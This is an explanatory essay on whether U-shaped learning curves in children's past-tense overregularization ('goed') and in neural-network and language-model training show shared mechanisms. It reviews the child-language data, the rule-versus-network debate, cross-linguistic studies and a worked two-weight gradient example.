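# What learning trajectories reveal about whether models and humans share internal mechanisms

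## What children do with irregular verbs, and how a model's training can be replayed

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Some developers release copies of a model saved during training, along with the finished version. Researchers can use these copies to follow how the model's abilities appear and sometimes get worse, much as a psychologist follows a child through years of recordings. The English past tense is a good case for examining whether a model whose abilities develop like a child's also works like a person inside, because children's learning of it is documented in unusual detail and psychologists have argued over neural-network models of it since 1986.

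For *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004) recorded 330 hours of conversation between a boy they call Brian and his mother, between his second and fourth birthdays. Brian first said "went" at two years and three months. At two years and ten months he began saying "goed" as well, and he used both for about two months. In one batch of recordings, three of his four past tenses of "go" were "goed". Just after his third birthday the proportion was one in fifteen, and then the error disappeared from the recordings. Brian almost certainly had enough evidence for the correct form before he first said "goed". By then the recordings included 21 correct uses by him and 1,040 by his mother, and they captured only 8 to 10% of what he said.

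Psychologists call this error overregularization because the child applies a regular pattern, here "add -ed", to a word that is an exception. When performance on the same items goes from good to worse to good again, it follows a U-shaped curve. Suppose the learner is a language model with 154 saved copies. For each copy, a researcher can compute whether "went" or "goed" is the more probable continuation of "Yesterday she". If the preference for "went" forms, weakens and returns, the model has a curve shaped like Brian's. It is much less obvious what we can infer from that curve about how the model produces the past tense.

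### What children say

Children can form the past tense of verbs they have never heard. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Berko showed children aged four to seven brightly coloured pictures and read out a text with a gap at the end. One picture showed a man swinging an object. Berko told the children that he knew how to "rick", a made-up verb, and that he had done the same thing yesterday. When asked to complete "Yesterday he...", 73% said "ricked". The same share said "melted", but only 33% produced "motted" from the made-up verb "mot", and most of the others just repeated "mot". Berko also included "bing" to tempt people into copying "sing" and "sang". Half of the twelve adults she tested said "bang" or "bung", but only one of the 86 children did.

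An experiment of this kind tests a child on a single day. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, 1992) traced the course over years, using 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from the spontaneous speech of 83 children. It divided the number of overregularized forms by the number of all irregular past-tense forms, right and wrong. This measure leaves out bare stems ("yesterday I come"), since a child who says that may not be trying to mark the past. The median rate was 2.5%. A later summary, *Why do children say "breaked"?* (Marcus, 1996), reports a rate of 4.2% on average for preschoolers, 2.5% for first graders, 1% for fourth graders and roughly one error in 25,000 opportunities for adults. Almost none of these children showed the textbook pattern in which "goed" replaces "went" for a while.

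A low average could still hide a bad month. An earlier draft of the study, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, covers 69 children and gives monthly figures for the four with the most useful long records:

| Child | Overall error rate | Worst month | Correct irregular forms before the first error | Chance of such a run if the rate never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2% | 6% | 424 | 0.0006 |
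| Sarah | 3% | 12% | 253 | 0.0004 |
| Eve | 7% | 21% | 8 | 0.54 |
| Abe | 23% | 50% | recordings start too late | – |

The errors are usually rare, but Brian's worst batch of recordings, with an error rate of 43.5% across all his irregular verbs, is close to Abe's. Rates on real irregular verbs are also far higher in experiments where the experimenter supplies the stem first, as Berko did. Marcus and colleagues cite one such experiment with rates of 29% for children of three and four and 49% for children of five and six. Hearing "swing" a moment earlier seems to make "swinged" easier to say. A test prompt that contains the stem might have a similar effect on a language model.

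The last column of the table helps show whether the U-shaped pattern is real. If a child makes errors at a constant rate *p*, the chance that the first *n* irregular forms are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, a run of early successes may only reflect short recordings. Adam's and Sarah's runs are far too long for that explanation, so they did get worse. Eve's eight correct forms are about what chance would produce. The children also began making errors on verbs they had previously used correctly, including 15 of the 23 verbs that Adam overregularized.

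Maratsos, in *More overregularizations after all* (2000), questioned how much the low averages show, because a pooled rate mostly reflects a few very common verbs, which children get right early under almost any theory. By his count, as Maslen and colleagues report it, Adam's overall rate is 3.6%, but his rate on verbs that occur fewer than ten times in his transcripts is 54% (Maratsos excluded some verbs that Marcus and colleagues had counted). Brian's rate likewise falls from 23% on his rarest verbs to under 2% on his most common. This seems to me the most useful correction to the 1992 figures, because a model comparison that pools all verbs would also hide high error rates on rare ones.

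Individual verbs follow even less regular patterns. In Abe's record, he often makes errors with "eat" at first but later masters it, rarely makes errors with "say", and swings between good and bad months with "win", with no trend. Adam overregularized "feel" at two years and eleven months and again in his last recording, more than two years later. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, call such oscillations, which come at different times for different verbs, "micro" U-shapes, a term they take from the psychologists Plunkett and Marchman. Marcus and colleagues fairly objected to that label because a string of coin flips also contains heads followed by tails followed by heads. If a child uses a verb three times in a month, nobody can tell a relapse from noise. Brian's denser recordings help a little. He overregularized 24 verbs, and "go" was the only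 one that clearly went through a stretch of frequent errors and then recovered. He was still making errors with six others, including "come" and "throw", with little sign of recovery as he neared four.

Children say "comed", but they rarely make the opposite error of treating a regular verb as irregular, such as saying "pang" for "pinged". Xu and Pinker (1995), in *Weird past tense forms*, searched 20,000 past-tense and participle forms from nine children for this and similar errors, including "brang" for "brought", blends such as "branged" and additions such as "walken". Together, these errors occurred in about 0.2% of opportunities. The asymmetry matters for any comparison with a model, because a learner that was merely confused about verbs would err in both directions.

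### How to test a model that cannot answer questions

A developer starts with a network whose weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, are random. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody tells the network that "went" is the past tense of "go", and it comes to handle verbs as it does because that helped to predict text.

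A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in this process. Researchers who study training often use the Pythia models, which Biderman and colleagues introduced in *Pythia* (2023). These models were all trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can look up exactly what a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) lists 154 checkpoints, saved at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousand steps up to 143,000. Each step covers 2.1 million tokens. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studies how two of the smaller models learn to handle ambiguous words, describes nine training runs per model, each from a different random starting point. Repeated runs, which are impossible with a child, let researchers check whether a dip comes from the learning process or from one unlucky start.

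An early checkpoint cannot follow instructions. If a researcher types "What is the past tense of *go*?" and gets nonsense back, the failure could lie in the verb or in the question. The way round this is to skip the question and read off the probabilities. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context:

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *p*(*w* | context)

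If "went" has a probability of 1/8 after "Yesterday she", its surprisal is 3 bits. If "goed" has a probability of 1/1024, its surprisal is 10 bits. The 7-bit gap means the model gives "went" 128 times the probability of "goed". Models often split a rare form such as "goed" into pieces, but the two forms can still be compared. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given what came before, so the surprisals of the pieces add up to the surprisal of the whole word.

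Two sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "Yesterday she went home" and "Yesterday she goed home", form a minimal pair. The model passes the item if the correct sentence has the lower total surprisal. The same test works on untrained, half-trained and finished models, so it can produce a learning curve. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) applied it to 705 checkpoints from models of five sizes. On most kinds of grammatical contrast, accuracy barely changed over the first 100 million tokens and then rose steeply, and on several it dipped at around that point before recovering. Pythia passes 100 million tokens between its checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. The two sets of models differ in many ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an early dip in Pythia could fall among a handful of checkpoints,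 while the later ones are 2.1 billion tokens apart.

For the past tense, pass or fail is too coarse a score. A closer parallel to the children's figures is

*p*(goed) / (*p*(went) + *p*(goed))

which is the fraction that Marcus and colleagues computed, with probabilities in place of counts. It rests on the assumption that a model's probabilities can stand in for how often a speaker would say each form. Grant that, and Adam's worst month, at 6%, corresponds to a checkpoint at which "went" is still about sixteen times as probable as "goed". Such a model would pass the minimal pair at every checkpoint from the first "went" onwards, and a researcher who plotted only accuracy would report that it had no U-shaped curve. ("Goed" is also the Dutch word for "good", which is one reason among several to test many verbs.)

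### Same behaviour, same task, same procedure

If the curves match, "the model does what the child does" could mean three things. The two may give the same answers on the items tested. They may have solved the same task, so they would also agree on untested items. Or they may reach their answers by the same internal procedure, which is what "shared mechanism" means here.

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction between three levels of description. The computational level covers what a system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Brains and computer chips differ at the implementation level. A model and a human match at the computational level if they solve the same task, and at the algorithmic level if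 they share a mechanism. Agreement on a list of test items is not enough to establish either match.

A printed list of every English verb with its past tense agrees with an adult on every verb it contains. But it has no entry for a made-up verb like "rick", so it doesn't solve the task that the children in Berko's study solved. A program that stores the irregular forms and adds "-ed" to everything else can produce both "went" and "ricked", and so can a network that handles all verbs through one set of connections. They solve the same task by different procedures, and theorists of the past tense have been arguing over which is closer to a child's. High performance does not settle the question. Kirov and Cotterell argue that modern networks learn the English past tense well enough to escape most of the old criticisms, but they say in the same paper that they cannot tell whether such a network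 has one internal route or two.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "striking parallels" between a model's learning trajectory and a child's. Part of its evidence comes from studies that prompted models to write as children of various ages. Such imitation shows what a model has learned about children, but not the order in which it learned anything. The review also proposes that the structure of language may push any learner along a similar path. That may well be true, but then the similarity comes from the task, and learners with quite different procedures would share it.

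Development is worth studying mainly because finished performance leaves so little to compare. An adult who errs once in 25,000 opportunities and a model that errs about as rarely will agree on nearly everything, even if they work differently inside. Learners make more errors, and different procedures should produce different ones. Children start to overregularize at about the time they begin to mark regular verbs reliably. By Marcus's figures, Adam marked regular verbs in 8% of the places that called for it before his first overregularization and in 73% afterwards. Children overregularize least the verbs their parents use most, and they rarely apply an irregular pattern to a regular verb, as in "pang" for "pinged". A model might show a U-shaped curve for "went" and still fail to match any of this. Its dip might come long before it can extend "-ed" to new verbs, for example, or it might produce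 as many errors like "pang" as like "goed". Such mismatches would be evidence against a shared procedure, which the finished model's correct answers could never provide.

Passing all of these checks would rule out some possible procedures but still leave more than one. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) found overregularization in networks trained on regression problems, which contain no words, and found it stronger where exceptions were rare. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) concludes that matching curves are only correlational evidence about mechanisms of change, and calls for experiments that alter the training data, its order or the architecture and check whether the trajectory changes as predicted. Developers can run such experiments on a model, for example by retraining it with fewer irregular verbs. A child's upbringing can't be repeated,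 and *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) notes that there is little room for drastic experiments on human learning, which leaves what children say as the main evidence about them.

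## Choosing a pattern to test: what the past-tense debate teaches

Both sides in the past-tense debate agreed that children sometimes say "goed" after they have learned "went", but they disagreed about the mechanism that causes the error. Forty years later, the debate is a good guide to choosing a developmental pattern to test, because many patterns that looked decisive turned out to fit both theories.

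### Two explanations of "goed"

Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince defended a theory in which a rule adds "-ed" to any verb stem, while memory stores the past tenses of the exceptions. English has about 180 of these exceptions, according to Prasada and Pinker's *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* (1993). Recalling "went" blocks the rule. A young child's memory for "went" is still weak, so the child sometimes fails to recall it, applies the rule and says "goed". McClelland and Patterson, who reviewed the debate in 2002 as opponents of this theory, describe the rule as uniform, meaning that it works the same way regardless of a verb's meaning, sound or frequency.

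Irregular verbs come in families such as "sing/sang" and "ring/rang", and people occasionally extend a family to a similar-sounding verb, which is where "brang" comes from. The theory therefore holds that the memory works by similarity, much as a neural network does, and that the rule handles everything else.

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) proposed that a single network handles all verbs. The same connections produce "went" and "walked", and no part of the network contains a rule. New verbs get "-ed" because so many familiar verbs take it. On this account, a child says "goed" when the effect of all those regular verbs temporarily outweighs what the child has learned about "go".

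The theories make different predictions on several points:

| | Rule plus memory | One network |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the errors | fairly sudden, when the child acquires the rule | gradual, as regular verbs accumulate |
| Typical error | "-ed" on an irregular verb | depends on the mix of verbs; can include irregular endings on regular verbs and blends |
| Effect of a verb's own frequency | on irregular verbs only | on all verbs |
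| Effect of similar-sounding verbs | on irregular verbs only | on all verbs |
| A new verb that resembles no other | "-ed" | uncertain |

The table omits the U-shaped curve for "went" because both theories predict it. Both also predict more errors on rare irregular verbs, which give a child less chance to memorise them and a network less chance to adjust its connections. The frequency row separates the theories less clearly than it appears to. In experiments from 1990, adults who saw a verb stem on a screen took longer to produce rare irregular past tenses than common ones, but frequency made no such difference for regular verbs. A rule predicts this result, but a network could come close to it, since "walked" gets support from hundreds of other regular verbs and depends less on its own frequency.

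The error row is more useful. If a rule handles the verbs that memory doesn't, errors like "pang" for "pinged" should be rare at every age. A single network could also avoid these errors, but only if its training happened to discourage them.

### How the 1986 network came to overregularize

Rumelhart and McClelland's network took the sounds of a verb stem as input and produced the sounds of its past tense. Words differ in length and the network had a fixed number of units, so Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" becomes (start, k, ay), (k, ay, m) and (ay, m, end). With 35 speech sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 possible triples, and a network with one input unit and one output unit for each triple would have needed about two billion connections.

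They therefore described each triple by the features of its sounds. One unit came on for any triple of a stop or nasal consonant, a vowel, and another stop or nasal, which covers both (k, ay, m) and the sounds of "map". Each triple switched on 16 such units, and 460 units were enough to represent the whole vocabulary. Rumelhart and McClelland also switched on many of the units for closely related triples, so that what the network learned about one verb would spread to verbs that sound like it.

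Every one of the 460 input units had a connection to every one of the 460 output units, which makes 211,600 weights, all zero at the start. To produce a past tense, the network added up the input to each output unit *i*:

net*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aⱼ* *wᵢⱼ*

Here *aⱼ* is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight between them. The output unit then came on with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(net*ᵢ* − *θᵢ*) / *T*))

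where *θᵢ* is the unit's threshold and *T* sets how random the choice is.

During training, the program compared each output unit with the correct past tense. If the unit was right, nothing changed. If it was off and should have been on, every weight from an active input unit went up by 1 and the threshold went down by 1. If it was on and should have been off, those weights went down by 1 and the threshold went up by 1. The procedure was the same for "go" and "walk", and nothing in it marked a verb as regular or irregular.

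The training schedule did treat the two groups differently, in effect:

| Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 2 | 8 | 10 rounds alone, then 190 rounds with the next group |
| 410 of medium frequency | 334 | 76 | the same 190 rounds |
| 86 rare | 72 | 14 | testing only |

Over the first ten rounds, the network became good at the eight common irregular verbs. At the eleventh round, the share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80%. From about round 11 to round 30, forms such as "goed" were stronger than the correct ones. After that, the correct forms were stronger again, and by round 200 the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

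Rumelhart and McClelland explained the dip with a network small enough to check by hand. It had eight input and eight output units, and each input or output pattern switched on three of the eight. The rule was to keep the first two active units and swap unit 7 for unit 8 or the reverse, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. One exception, 1-4-7, stayed as it was. They first trained the network on one regular pair and the exception, 20 times each, and it got each output unit right about 90% of the time. With only two pairs to learn, it made no difference that one was an exception.

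Then they trained it on all 18 patterns, 17 of them regular. Each regular pattern that contained unit 7 shifted the weights towards swapping it, and the exception shifted them back only once in every 18 patterns. After ten rounds the network was swapping unit 7 in the exception too. After 40 it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it nearly always got it right. By then it made few errors on the regular patterns, so they barely changed the weights, and the corrections from the exception could build up.

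The full network also matched children in finer ways. The linguist Joan Bybee and the psychologist Dan Slobin had found that preschoolers tend to leave verbs ending in "t" or "d" unchanged, and the network developed the same tendency. It regularized verbs like "blow" most and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least, as children do. These matches, which came from a procedure with no rule in it, made the model persuasive.

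The learning curves were limited, however, because they compared the strength of only four answers for each irregular verb, which Rumelhart and McClelland had chosen in advance: the correct past tense, the bare stem, the stem with "-ed" and the past tense with "-ed". Allowing any string of sounds as an answer throughout training would have taken more than three years of computer time, so they ran that open test only once, at the end, on the 86 rare verbs. The correct form was among the strong responses for 60 of the 72 regular verbs, but the network also produced "membled" for "mailed", "toureder" for "toured", "dripted" for "dripped" and "slept" for "slipped". A curve based on the four chosen answers would have missed nearly all of these errors.

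### Pinker and Prince's objections, and the replies

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), attacked both the model and the idea that it made rules unnecessary. They estimated, according to Kirov and Cotterell, that the network preferred the correct past tense for only about 67% of English verbs. They also criticized how it encoded sounds. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight", but the two words contain exactly the same triples of sounds, so the network could not tell them apart. The network could also have learned to reverse the sounds of every word, turning "brag" into "garb", which no human language does.

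The most important objection here is that the network's performance dipped when a large batch of regular verbs arrived, and the experimenters had chosen when that would be. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change, but argued that children can learn past tenses only for verbs they already know in the present, and that early vocabularies are small and then grow explosively. Pinker and Prince countered with evidence that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in parents' speech stays constant while children are learning, and that irregular verbs do not dominate the early vocabulary. Marcus and colleagues later found no support in their transcripts for the idea that an increase in regular verbs sets off the errors.

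The objection removes the U-shaped curve as evidence for either side, though it does not prove that children have a rule. Given the same schedule, a learner that can form a rule and also memorize verbs would have little reason to form one after seeing only two regular verbs. It would have good reason to once it saw 336, so it would probably start to overregularize at round 11 as well.

Pinker and Prince made a similar point about two of the model's finer successes, the behaviour of verbs ending in "t" or "d" and the order in which children master the different irregular families. They did not dispute that the network reproduced these facts, but argued that its explanations were indistinguishable from those a rule-based theory could give.

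They had more success with error types. The network produced "pang" for "pinged" too often, and it also produced blends such as "ated". Pinker held that children say "ated" only when they have mistaken "ate" for a present-tense verb. But Rumelhart and McClelland counted the blends as a success, because the psychologist Stan Kuczaj had found that four of the five oldest children he studied added "-ed" to past forms more often than to stems. Three of those four were regularizing less than 12% of the time, though, so the finding rests on few errors. Errors like "pang" are better evidence against the network because nobody disputes that children rarely make them.

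Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman addressed the schedule objection. In 1991 they trained networks with an extra layer of units on invented verbs that took a suffix, changed a vowel, stayed the same, or had an unrelated past tense. They kept the vocabulary fixed during training and varied how many verbs belonged to each type and how often each verb occurred. Performance on individual verbs still got worse and recovered, at different times for different verbs. In 1993 they let the vocabulary grow gradually from a small starting set, which is closer to a child's experience than one sudden jump. Early on, the network handled each verb separately. Once the vocabulary was large enough, it began extending the regular ending to new verbs and sometimes to irregular ones.

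These replies showed that a single network does not need Rumelhart and McClelland's abrupt schedule to overregularize, though they used a simplified setting with artificial words of a fixed length and a few patterns. The errors still could not distinguish a single network from a rule-based learner, because a rule-based learner could also produce them as its vocabulary grew. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on the debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had won.

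### Modern networks and made-up verbs

Kirov and Cotterell reopened the debate with a type of network that engineers were then using for translation. One part read the sounds of a stem in order and another produced the past tense sound by sound, so the network didn't need the triples. They used 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular. They trained the network on 80% of the verbs, counting each verb once and keeping the data the same throughout. It got 98.9% of unseen regular verbs right. It got only 28.6% of unseen irregular verbs right, or five verbs, and three of those were prefixed forms of verbs it had trained on, such as "retell". It added "-ed" to every other unseen irregular verb, as a person would with an unfamiliar verb. It produced no blends like "ated". Individual verbs oscillated during training, but Kirov and Cotterell saw no clear overall U.

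They then compared the network with people on made-up verbs such as "rife", whose past tense might be "rifed" or "rofe". The linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had asked 24 people to produce past tenses for 74 of these verbs. Kirov and Cotterell measured how closely the ranking of verbs by the network's probabilities matched the ranking by people's choices, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. A program that learns explicit rules from examples scored 0.35 and 0.36.

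This advantage did not hold up well. In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater retrained the network from different random starting points and found that its agreement with people changed from run to run. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney) gives the range as 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. A single training run could therefore have shown a fair match or almost none. When Corkery and colleagues treated each run as one participant and pooled the answers, as one would with people, the fit was still weak.

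Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, repeated the exercise with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They varied the training data and how they labelled the verbs, and agreement with people's production of regular forms ranged from −0.19 to 0.70 across versions. People's answers also varied more than the models' did. For 57 of the 58 made-up verbs, some people produced an irregular form, while the two best-fitting models gave only regular forms for 27 and 36 of the verbs.

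Ma and Gao also tested the effects of two kinds of frequency, how many different verbs follow a pattern and how often each verb occurs. When they cut the number of regular verbs in each round of training from 283 to 48, the basic model's accuracy on new regular verbs fell from 77% to about 59%. Repeating individual irregular verbs more often mainly helped with irregular verbs. Ma and Gao take this difference as a sign that the models have some abstract category of "regular verb". That inference looks weak, because the regular pattern also gets stronger as more verbs follow it in Rumelhart and McClelland's network, which has no such category.

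Their count of error types is more informative. The models made 144 errors by treating a regular verb as irregular, such as "foun" for "fined". That is 1.5% of opportunities, given 60 test verbs and five runs of each of the 32 versions of the model. In children's speech, all errors of this general kind came to about 0.2%. The comparison is rough, since the models had never trained on these verbs and children know many of the verbs they use. Still, the models' accuracy on regular verbs, which was above 93%, does not show this difference.

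### Languages where the default is not the majority

A more serious problem with English as a test case is that its regular pattern is also by far the most common one, so a learner that copied the majority would look as if it had a rule. Deniz Beser makes this point in *Falling Through the Gaps* (2021) and recommends testing languages where the regular pattern is not the most common. German plurals are the standard example. Nouns take one of five endings, and speakers seem to fall back on the rarest, "-s", when nothing else fits. Adam Wiemerslage, Shiran Dudy and Katharina Kann, in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022), trace the use of German in this debate to a 1995 argument by Marcus and colleagues against neural models.

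Kate McCurdy, Sharon Goldwater and Adam Lopez asked German speakers for the plurals of made-up nouns and gave the same nouns to networks like Kirov and Cotterell's (*Inflecting when there's no majority*, 2020). The networks chose "-e" for about 80% of the nouns, compared with 45% for the speakers. Because "-e" was also the speakers' most common choice, a researcher who recorded only the most common answer would have seen no difference between the two groups.

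A later study by Verna Dankers and colleagues looked inside a network trained on German plurals. According to Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues, the network used a noun's gender and final letters, as a sensible set of rules would, but it also used the word's length to predict the rare "-s". This shortcut has no basis in German grammar, though it can still produce the right plural.

These studies mostly examined models after training. Payne and Kodner, in *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*, recall that the original critics wanted models not only to be accurate but also to show children's temporary setbacks and their preference for making verbs regular rather than irregular. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*, argue that researchers disagree about modern networks largely because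 they train and score them inconsistently, and that evaluations should include a comparison with the course of human development.

The group's earlier conference paper, *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models* (Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues, 2023), gives detailed results for English, German and Arabic. The group took English and German words from speech addressed to children, and Arabic words from a large body of annotated text. Common words were more likely to enter the training set first. They trained three kinds of network on 100 words, then on 200 and so on, up to 600 for German and 1,000 for the others, and repeated this with five different samples. Their curves therefore show how results change as the vocabulary grows, whereas a series of checkpoints shows how they change during a single training run.

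In English, the most accurate of the three networks got worse at 300 words and then improved. Its error rates would look like a child's U-shaped curve on a graph, but when the researchers sorted the errors, they found that the rise came from treating regular verbs as irregular, such as "twet" for "tweeted". Children's setbacks come from overregularizing, the opposite error, in which they treat irregular verbs as regular. At 1,000 words this network mostly overregularized, but a transformer trained on the same words still made more errors of the other kinds, including nonsense such as "correspood" for "corresponded".

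Arabic gave a similar result. Some nouns form the plural with a suffix, and others change their internal vowels and structure. For a period, Palestinian children add the feminine suffix both to nouns that should take the masculine one and to nouns that should change internally. The most accurate network showed no such period. Most of its errors were wrong internal changes, which children rarely produce.

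The German results matched children's development better than the English ones did. The endings emerged in roughly the order expected from children, and at around 300 to 400 nouns the network overused "-s" for a while, as children do. German therefore gave networks some support on development, although it had been evidence against them in tests with made-up nouns. However, the researchers sorted the errors from only one of their five samples. Overall accuracy typically differed by five or six percentage points between samples, so the English spike at 300 words may not appear in every one.

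Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues found an even clearer case of a network favouring an irregular pattern. In Spanish, "salir" (to leave) has the stem "sal-" in "sales" (you leave) but "salg-" in "salgo" (I leave) and throughout the present subjunctive, as in "salga". About 7% of verbs have a special stem in exactly these forms. In 2015, Andrew Nevins and colleagues showed Spanish speakers two forms of a made-up verb, such as "llutes" and "lluso", and asked for a third. Someone who had learned the pattern would use "llus-" in the subjunctive. The 107 participants used the irregular stem only 33% of the time.

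Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues gave the same items to transformers trained on Spanish verbs, with 12 separately trained models for each of three mixtures of regular and irregular verbs:

| | People | 10% irregular | 50% irregular | 90% irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole form as the irregular pattern predicts | 22% | 21% | 19% | 25% |
| Irregular stem used | 33% | 49% | 44% | 43% |
| Preference for regular forms (log ratio; 0 = none) | 0.62 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.29 |

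The models trained on a realistic mixture look almost exactly like people on the first row, but the other two rows show that they behave differently. People preferred the regular form by nearly two to one, while the models had no preference or favored the irregular form. The models cannot simply be copying the majority, since even those trained on 90% regular verbs used the irregular stem about half the time.

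The human results in this comparison are less settled than they look. When a different group of researchers asked Italian speakers to choose between two given forms, about 60% chose the irregular one. Choosing a form is easier than producing one, and Italian speakers may also apply the pattern to new words more readily. The Spanish participants also saw whole sentences, while the models did not. A mismatch between the models and people in one experiment may therefore be partly due to the task.

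### Checking a pattern before using it

A developmental pattern can distinguish two mechanisms only if one would produce it and the other, given the same experience, would not. If both would show a dip nine times out of ten, seeing the dip does not change the odds between them. Before running a comparison, researchers should therefore write down what the rival mechanism would do with the same data, and preferably build a model of it. The rule-learning program that Kirov and Cotterell used as a baseline shows why building one helps. It got every unseen regular verb right but failed on all the irregular verbs, including those in its training data. It would need a memory for exceptions before it could represent Pinker and Prince's theory.

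The scoring has to capture errors that nobody expected. For irregular verbs, it should distinguish "-ed" added to the stem, "-ed" added to the past form, an unchanged stem, a wrong irregular form and nonsense. It should count errors on regular verbs separately, with irregular forms such as "pang" for "ping" in their own category. Each count should be a share of the opportunities for that error, because English has many more regular verbs than irregular ones. The result should also hold across several runs, since the same network can match people in one run and not in the next.

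Suppose that "goed" becomes more probable over a series of checkpoints while "pang" does not, just as the model starts to give "ricked" for "rick". That rules out general confusion about verbs, but the model could still have a rule and a weak memory of "went", or it could be a single network in which regular verbs outweigh the exceptions. These two explanations differ on what causes the error. In Rumelhart and McClelland's network, the growing share of regular verbs caused it. In Pinker and Prince's theory, once the rule is in place, the error depends on how well the learner remembers "went", and adding more regular verbs should make little difference.

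## Finding out whether a U-shaped curve needs a humanlike mechanism

A model with just two adjustable parameters can switch from "went" to "goed" and back again, so a U-shaped curve does not require a humanlike mechanism. Noise, word frequency and the choice of test items can each produce an apparent U-shaped curve too, perhaps even in a model that has learned nothing about verbs.

### A learner with two weights

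Let an output of +1 mean "add -ed" and an output of −1 mean "use the irregular form". Every verb uses a shared weight *s*, and "go" also has its own weight *w*. The output for a regular verb is *s*, which should be +1. The output for "go" is *s* + *w*, which should be −1.

Training starts with "go" alone and both weights at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. Both weights contribute equally to the output, so they move together and stop at *s* = *w* = −0.5, where the output is −1 and the error is zero.

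Now add 49 regular verbs. The total error becomes

*E* = ½(*s* + *w* + 1)² + ½ · 49(*s* − 1)²

If the training steps are very small, the weights follow what mathematicians call gradient flow:

d*s*/d*t* = −(*s* + *w* + 1) − 49(*s* − 1)

d*w*/d*t* = −(*s* + *w* + 1)

At first the answer for "go" is still right, so *s* + *w* + 1 = 0 and *w* does not move. Each regular verb has an output of −0.5 where it should have +1, and together they push *s* upwards at a rate of 49 × 1.5 = 73.5. The output for "go" rises with *s*, but *w* starts to fall only once that output is wrong, and only one verb in fifty pushes *w* down.

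To find the peak, write *e* = *s* + *w* + 1 for the error on "go". The equations are linear, so *e* is a sum of two exponentials. Their rates are the roots of λ² − 51λ + 49 = 0, which are 50.02 and 0.98. With *e* = 0 and d*e*/d*t* = 73.5 at the start,

*e*(*t*) = 73.5 / (50.02 − 0.98) × [exp(−0.98*t*) − exp(−50.02*t*)]

The slope is zero at *t* = ln(50.02/0.98) / (50.02 − 0.98) ≈ 0.080. At that point, *e* = 1.499 × (0.924 − 0.018) ≈ 1.36, so the output for "go" is +0.36. With 9 regular verbs, the same steps give an initial push of 13.5, rates of 10.11 and 0.89, and a peak of only +0.06.

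| | *s* | *w* | Output for "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the regular verbs arrive | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Peak with 49 regular verbs | 0.94 | −0.59 | +0.36 |
| Peak with 9 regular verbs | 0.77 | −0.71 | +0.06 |
| End of training, in both cases | 1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

(The figures are rounded.) With 49 regular verbs, *s* has nearly stopped changing before *w* has changed much. With 9, *w* has more time to respond. The curve is the same whether we call *s* the rule and *w* the memory of "went", as someone who believes in rules might, or call them two connections in a network.

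### When the data stay the same

The example has the weakness of the 1986 training schedule: the error begins because the data changed. Suppose instead that all fifty verbs are there from the start. Whatever the initial weights, the error on "go" then has the form

*e*(*t*) = *C*₁ exp(−λ₁*t*) + *C*₂ exp(−λ₂*t*)

Its slope is zero only when exp((λ₁ − λ₂)*t*) = −λ₁*C*₁ / (λ₂*C*₂). The left side keeps growing with *t*, so this can happen at most once. A full U from an untrained start needs two turning points, because the output for "go" has to fall towards −1, climb back towards +1 and then fall again. Starting from *s* = *w* = 0, the two-weight learner's output rises straight to about +0.82 and then falls to −1. The learner makes the childlike error and recovers, but it doesn't get "go" right before the error.

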